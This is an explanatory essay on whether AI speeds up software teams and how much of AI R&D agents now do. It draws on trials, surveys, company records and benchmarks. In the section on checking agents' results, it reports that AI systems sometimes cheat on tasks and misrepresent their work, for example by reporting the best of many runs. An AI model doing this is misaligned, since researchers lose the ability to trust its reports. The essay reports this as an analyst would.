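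OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents doubled between March and October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. The company doesn't state a time horizon, but fitting a logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges gives a rough estimate.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
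|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie well outside the two bands. Still, the October figure of 16 minutes agrees with Naam's, although he adjusted his for vague requests and faulty tools. The calculation also reproduces his finding of slow growth, but only at 80%. The implied 50% horizon still grew substantially, rising 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months.

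The gap in level is also smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, that familiarity alone could explain the gap. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten for this effect, but he applies it at 80%, where the gap is widest.

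Agents have become much better at long tasks but hardly any better at reaching an 80% success rate, perhaps partly because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anybody to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tries to correct for this and says his conclusions barely change, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

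Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for serving models. When easy and difficult kinds of work are mixed like this, task length predicts success less well and the curve flattens. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

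METR already warns against the reading that Naam criticizes. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the tasks need little context and have clear measures of success. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Naam credits METR with understanding the difference, and his criticism applies mainly to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of how much real research AI can take over. The companies' records are better evidence of that, though they rely on the companies' own estimates of how long each task would take and whether the agent succeeded.

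How useful a given success rate is depends on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task that it completes 46% of the time, and does the work herself whenever it fails. On average, the agent saves her 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes, minus the time she spends checking its work. She keeps nearly all of that saving if a test suite can check the work in a minute, but if she has to read the code closely for an hour and a half, it would be faster on average to do the task herself.

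## Does AI make software teams faster, and is the software as good?

Benchmarks leave out the time that people spend checking an agent's work and redoing the tasks it failed. To measure the net effect, researchers compare programmers who have AI with programmers who don't, or the same programmers before and after they get it. Their results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. Wittig and Mailach reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically used five.

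### Early trials of autocomplete

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which tested GitHub Copilot when it could only suggest code as people typed. Programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time than those without. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that most programming is nothing like this task, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. In a later trial at Google, also with a set task, developers using AI took 21% less time.

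Cui and colleagues tested the same kind of tool in ordinary jobs, giving randomly chosen programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company access to an AI assistant. Across all 4,867 programmers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). The combined estimate is uncertain, and results varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites gains in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Less experienced programmers gained the most. Senior programmers who knew their codebase well had little or no measurable gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

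Trials like these measure output in pull requests, commits or lines of code, and AI can raise all three without anybody getting more done. It may write longer code for the same job, or make it easier to split one change into two.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR designed their trial to avoid artificial tasks and measures of output that can be inflated. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed before the toss, programmers couldn't improve the result by splitting them up or padding the code.

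The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each. When the programmers were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%, so they thought the one-hour job had taken 48 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the real times at about 0.6.

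Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where the AI had the least to add.

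Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but they showed a similar slowdown, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues think the setting was unusually hard for AI because the projects were large and mature and the programmers knew them intimately. They don't claim that AI slowed down most programmers even at the time, and the models they tested are now far behind current ones.

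### Why the next trial failed

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In an update on 24 February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks, and explained why it did not trust the results.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them again, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
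| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, AI had gone from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up, though both of the new intervals include zero. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which complicated the comparison. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

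Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI shortens six of them to 1.9 hours each and the other four to half an hour each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If she keeps those last four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. She will want to keep more tasks out as agents improve.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing. One participant finished none of the tasks in which AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw results suggest, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

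Each of METR's options has a drawback. It could go back to fixed tasks, which are less realistic, or pay more for shorter and stricter experiments. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less willing to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

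No randomised trial appears to have tested late-2026 agents on programmers' everyday work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closest, but it compared people using an agent with people using a chatbot, so nobody in it worked without AI. The controlled evidence stops about a year ago, and agents have improved greatly since then.

### What programmers say about themselves

Surveys are more up to date, but METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust them. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

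Looking back, the same people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and it found that programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were faster. The trial involved different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR also looked closely at seven survey respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

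Surveys can also miss the time that one person's use of AI takes from others. The survey at the company in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked technical staff how many hours their own tool had saved or lost them, but not how long they spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI. Some also said that prompting and checking could take longer than the tool saved. Still, 51% said that agents reduced the mental effort of their work, while 31% said that agents increased it. People may easily mistake less effort for less time, which would help explain the error in METR's trial.

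### A company that asked for double

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, though employees usually choose whether to use AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers over 28 months. It compared each person's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

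The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, and the main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when people started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came gradually as they used it more. This gradual gain may explain why METR saw no learning in the first 30 to 50 hours. But the models were also improving during those months, and the team couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of greater use. Stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14% to 18%, and the higher figure was not statistically significant. These methods probably understate a gain that grows over time.

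The engineers were under orders to double a measure of their output, but the gain did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster than output, from $42 per programmer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

AI also raised output more in newer repositories. The gain was 44% in those created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI helps least in old and complex projects.

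*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could use Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent. Those who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four months of data. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they note that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

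### The queue for review

Reviewers have not sped up as much as the people who write code. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). The number of completed features did not change by a statistically significant amount, though a small increase could have gone undetected.

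The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often and left 35% more comments per pull request. Companies put 14% more of their staff on review, but this was not enough to keep up with the extra code.

A new feature for the hospital's booking system might need five days of coding. With the old average review time, it would be ready after about 12 days. If an agent cuts the coding time by 40%, to three days, but review now takes 10.48 days, patients get the feature after about 13.5 days, later than before.

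Waiting times can jump like this because queues respond badly to small increases in traffic. In a simple model where requests arrive at random, with *a* requests a day and reviewers who can handle *c* a day, the average time to get through is:

days = 1 / (c − a)

If 20 requests arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 22, each takes half a day to get through review. If requests rise by 7.5%, to 21.5 a day, each takes two days. A 23% increase would bring 24.6 requests a day, more than the reviewers can handle, and the backlog would grow until they worked longer or read less carefully.

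At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. AI review had made much less difference across Chen and Stratton's companies, where 80% had such a tool by March 2026 but agents took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests. Chen and Stratton think the review bottleneck could shrink considerably if AI wrote code that needed less checking, but they had not seen this in their data.

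### From code to finished software

The same loss appears at later stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which found the low elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and human review, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

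| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The improvement appears very large when measured in lines of code, but only moderate when measured in releases. Releases are the better measure of finished software, but relatively few programmers in the sample made any, so the release figure is based on a smaller group. The data cover only public projects.

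The study's elasticity of 0.25 implies a ceiling on what faster coding can do by itself. If coding accounts for a share *s* of the cost, σ is the elasticity, and people put no more effort into the later stages, then even unlimited free code raises output by no more than:

limit = 1 / (1 − s)^(σ / (1 − σ))

When coding is half of the cost and the elasticity is 0.25, the limit is about 1.26. Amdahl's law gives a limit of 2 for the same split because it assumes that programmers spend the hours they save on the rest of the work. A company that wants a gain of more than 26% therefore has to move people, or AI, to review, testing and release.

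The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and Chrome's Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data.

Evidence on delivery is mixed. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software, examined 28 million automated runs. O'Reilly describes the results as a surge of work on side branches, with flat or declining throughput on the main branch, where finished changes go. Activity rose by 59%, while the median team's main-branch throughput fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of main-branch builds succeeded, a five-year low. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, links AI adoption to higher throughput but also to less stable releases, according to Dubach. Teams that adopt AI differ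 in other ways, so neither result shows that AI caused the changes.

### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the output may be missing because staff used agents for work that was never meant to produce it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, staff said they used agents for much work outside their usual tasks, including unfamiliar code, exploration and jobs they would otherwise have put off. Forty-four described something they had done in the past month that they would not have done without the agent.

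This makes it hard to say what "faster" means. Suppose a programmer's usual work takes 40 hours a week. With AI it takes 32, and she spends the other 8 building dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She is 1.25 times as fast at her usual work (40/32). If the dashboards count too, she did 80 hours' worth of work in 40, which makes her twice as fast. But she would never have built them by hand, because they weren't worth a week of her time.

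The gain in value is between the two, and closer to the first if the dashboards are minor. METR suspects that people who report large speedups are often answering the second question. METR (2026) also identifies a problem with estimates based on AI transcripts. People give AI the particular tasks it does well, so a fivefold saving on those doesn't mean a fivefold saving on every task of that type.

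New work can still be valuable, as the Bun port was, even if it saves nobody any hours.

### Bugs, security and upkeep

If AI-written code is worse, a team may gain speed now but lose it later to the extra work that poor code causes, which programmers call *technical debt*. The most useful studies follow projects before and after they adopt AI and compare them with similar projects.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after Copilot arrived in 2021, open-source projects in the languages it supported best added 17.7% more lines of code but only 4.3% more pull requests, and contributors had to rework more of those requests. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studied agents and found that warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18%, while cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow,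 rose by about 39%. These increases lasted even where the gain in speed faded. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a similar study of projects that adopted Cursor, where warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41% after a brief gain in speed.

Two separate groups of projects showed much the same result, which is fairly strong evidence that early agents left code harder to maintain. But part of the increase may come from having more code rather than worse code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites earlier research in which technical debt in human-written code also accumulated mainly when people added new code. Maintainers have to deal with the total debt in either case.

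Evidence on duplicated code is weaker. In the best-known study, the analytics company GitClear analyzed 211 million changed lines of code, but the data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* cites controlled studies that found no significant increase in security flaws when people used AI. This is more reassuring about each piece of code than about a whole system, because if a company writes 30% more code with the same number of flaws per line, it gets 30% more flaws. At some companies, fewer people are also now reading each change.

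The company with the doubling target is an important counterexample. Reviews there became thinner, but reverts, which undo changes already merged, stayed flat as a share of pull requests. Programmers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but reverts are a poor measure of whether working code is hard to change. Programmers may also have given AI the safer jobs.

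In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. An early version of Chen and Stratton's study found that code quality did not seem to suffer, according to Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineers' work. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that newer models write correct code more reliably, though they still do worse when a task involves many interdependent parts.

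Teams can probably influence the outcome too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* found that projects with instruction files for their agents lost less quality after adopting the agents. The files may be the reason, but teams that write down their conventions are probably careful anyway, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effect of the files from the effect of the care.

Maintenance also depends on whether anybody understands the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, people finished a web development task with either an agent, which wrote the code for them, or a chatbot, in which case they wrote it themselves. They then answered questions about their code and extended it without the agent. Agents made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of their code. Novices with agents handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. This poorer understanding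 may matter less than it used to if agents also do the maintenance, at least until an agent gets stuck and a person has to take over.

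## How much of the work of AI research is now done by AI?

AI companies have the same review queues and maintenance problems as other software companies. But besides writing software, their researchers choose which ideas to try, work out whether a result is real, and persuade colleagues to use it in the next model. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure this other work.

### Six phases of AI R&D

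Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. It is too vague to be much help with AI research. Its first task for computer research scientists, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything they do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, provides a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases.

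Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same training text if it saw the easy passages first. Her idea would go through the phases like this.

| Phase | What it covers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judge whether the idea is worth two weeks and a hundred chips |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Define "easy" and plan a fair comparison |
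| Build | Code and datasets | Sort the text and change the training program |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Start the runs, watch them and restart any that crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment | Work out whether the gain is real or just luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Convince the team that trains the next main model |

Epoch also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Levels 3 and 4 matter most at present. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

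Epoch admits that its ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research, and AI may not need every step. A researcher writes a memo because her colleagues can't read everything she did, but an agent could read the full record.

### How much work does AI lead?

Anthropic rated its own work on this scale and published the results in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude was leading 26% of its AI R&D by August. Chan and colleagues report that the figure was 1% in March.

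According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" when a person describes the goal in general terms and monitors the work while Claude does most of it from start to finish. On more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts under close direction. That figure includes the 26% that Claude led, so people were still making the decisions as they went along on roughly two-thirds of the work. None of the work reached level 5, at which Claude would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

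So "leads" means less here than in ordinary speech. We expect someone who leads a research project to have had a say in choosing it, but Claude can count as leading a task that a person picked, interrupted twice and then approved.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. Work can move from level 3 to level 4 just because an engineer now checks in twice a day instead of every half hour. If a lot of work was just below level 4 in March, a modestly better model could have moved much of it up. Still, there has been a large change since 2025. In an Anthropic staff survey that year, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

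METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. These findings are consistent with AI leading a quarter of the company's work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement.

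In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for each day a person worked, OpenAI reported on 6 September. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI counted only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday.

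The figure also includes every subagent and every agent running in parallel. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts it at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, or an average of about one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

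Some researchers use AI much more than others. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the infrastructure, so some of the difference probably comes from their having different jobs. But some of it may come from habit. If so, use could grow a lot even if the models stopped improving.

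### Building and running experiments

AI does the largest share of the work in the build phase. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Yet in March Claude was leading only 1% of the company's R&D. Evidently, people were closely directing much of the work that produced this code.

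Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if Claude wrote all of it, only an eighth could have replaced code that engineers would once have written themselves. The rest is additional, and some of it is surely less valuable than what they wrote when code took longer to write. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its staff don't entirely agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

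According to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated*, AI generated 75% of Google's new code in 2026, and engineers then approved it. The share was 50% in autumn 2025 and just over a quarter in October 2024. These figures cover the whole company, most of which does not develop AI models. Chan and colleagues note that Google also reports using AI in almost all its technical design and its work on research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This description could apply to a company anywhere from level 1 to level 4.

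OpenAI has the best evidence on how the use of AI varies between phases of research, because it sorted its agents' output using Epoch's list of categories. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every category, with especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

Researchers also ask one another for help less often. Posts have declined in one of their main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where posts have increased to make up for it. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. This is better evidence than a survey because it doesn't rely on people's estimates of how much time they saved.

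The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

Outside benchmarks show the same progress on well-defined parts of the job, where somebody else has already set the problem. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. *Automating AI Research*, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past machine-learning contests, and the best agent's score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

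PostTrainBench requires more judgement. An agent receives a small language model that has only learned to predict text, and must train it to do as well as possible on a given benchmark. The agent gets ten hours on one GPU and has to choose the data and the training method itself. By April 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28% across four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had trained.

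Clark describes this as about half of the human improvement, which is slightly generous, because half the score is half the improvement only if the models scored zero before the agents trained them. If the models started at 10%, the agents achieved about 40% of the human improvement.

The comparison is also unfair to both sides. The developers had whole teams and far more computing power, but they were building general-purpose models, while each agent could concentrate on a single benchmark. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4, which are well behind today's models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

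### How often people step in

In September OpenAI said it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised a year earlier. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose between January and July, but the company says the agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

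Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. But it sorted the tasks by how clear the problem was, so an open-ended task may still be one that a person could finish quickly. Both companies also used AI to judge which sessions had succeeded, and an AI judge can accept a plausible result that the researcher later finds to be wrong.

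GPT‑6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Yet OpenAI's staff say agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure, probably because the bugs there are different. When a program can't find its data, it stops with an error message, and the agent can tell at once whether its repair worked. When a program counts some of the data twice, training may run normally and produce a model that is 2% worse than it should be, so somebody has to suspect a bug before they can look for it.

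### Whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ran an AI safety project from the first hypothesis to the final result. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The researchers had two scores to compare with. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A supervision method trains the strong model using only the weak model's imperfect answers, and its score is the share of the gap it recovers:

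share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a result of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%. They proposed and tested ideas, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and designed every experiment themselves.

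The agents also worked longer, for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week would put in about 80. Given ten weeks, the researchers might have closed much of the gap too, although paying them would have cost far more than the $18,000 of computing the agents used.

A more serious problem is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the agents could keep trying ideas until one scored well. Some of what they found may have suited only the small models in the experiment. Human researchers also produce methods that work on small models and fail on large ones, so this doesn't show that agents are worse at finding methods that transfer. But the 97% measures how well they did on the test, and Anthropic wanted a method it could use.

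Another system, the AI Scientist, also writes up its results. Lu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues report that it came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review in early 2025 at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the conferences that host them. The team submitted three of the system's papers, and the reviewers accepted one, which reported that a training technique had not helped. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. It shows that a system could carry out nearly all the phases of research by itself, but not that the resulting research was valuable.

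According to METR (2026), agents do better than people on research tasks when the budget is small and worse when it is large. People keep finding improvements after the agents run out of useful ideas. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally well the *expenditure horizon*. METR's evidence comes from benchmarks of 2024 and 2025, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment were still ahead at $18,000, so the horizon has probably risen. If agents stayed ahead at any budget across all of AI R&D, there would be no horizon, and METR notes that many definitions would then count AI R&D as automated.

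In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's capability index. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so these tasks are probably closest to the analyze and communicate phases.

People also have to judge whether an agent's results are right. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If an agent reports a 3% improvement from sorting the training text, the researcher needs to know whether the comparison was fair, and whether the agent ran the experiment once or reported the best of twenty versions. Checking this can take much of the time the agent saved.

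### Choosing what to work on

The decide phase has changed least. High-level planning makes up very little of the output of OpenAI's agents. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In July, for example, they paused some training. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at choosing problems and judging results, a skill researchers often call *research taste*.

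Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude does one part of this work, deciding what to do next. Its staff reviewed records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models only what had happened before each detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time, and the choice made by Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

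Claude won 64% of these comparisons, but Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than the company's staff. Claude might have done worse in the thousands of moments when the researcher chose well. The comparison between models is more informative because both faced the same 129 cases, but each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge was also a Claude model and may prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The improvement between models is probably real, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

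Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used published results to test whether human experts and an AI system could tell which of two competing research ideas had done better on a benchmark. Experts in language processing were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The system was right 64.4% of the time on the same kind of question. It used a tool for finding related papers and a version of GPT‑4.1 that the team had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas. Standard models without that training did no better than chance.

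That is good evidence that training can improve at least one kind of research judgement. It also casts some doubt on how well people judge research ideas, though the experts were judging brief descriptions of other people's ideas. A researcher knows much more about her own project, and she only has to be right about the few ideas she pursues.

### Can training produce research judgement?

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. For example, models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny, and now they can. But the company also takes seriously the possibility that more computing power and data won't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, progress might have to wait for a new kind of model.

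Researchers have spent years trying to get AI models to train and improve other models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that this has brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He cites Anthropic's charts, which measure how much work AI leads but not how original that work is.

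Clark also thinks AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas. One of his reasons is that nothing has replaced "move 37" as the standard example of machine creativity. The Go program AlphaGo played that move in 2016, and experts first took it for a mistake. Clark was writing before autumn 2026, when AI systems proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, so this part of his case is out of date. But mathematicians can check a proof in a way nobody can check a research plan, and people had already picked out those conjectures as important.

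Even so, Clark puts the chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, partly because he doubts that such research needs many radical ideas. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Elon Musk said in March that full automation at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, might come by the end of 2026 and would come no later than 2027. All three dates come from companies that are trying to automate AI research, or from people who work at them. These insiders know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to sound confident.

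I expect the answer to depend on how quickly a decision shows results, because training needs a very large number of scored attempts. Choosing the next step in an investigation shows results within hours, and AI companies have records of a huge number of such choices.

It may take a year or more to learn whether a company chose the right research programme, and it makes only a few such choices. It also can't repeat the year with a different choice.

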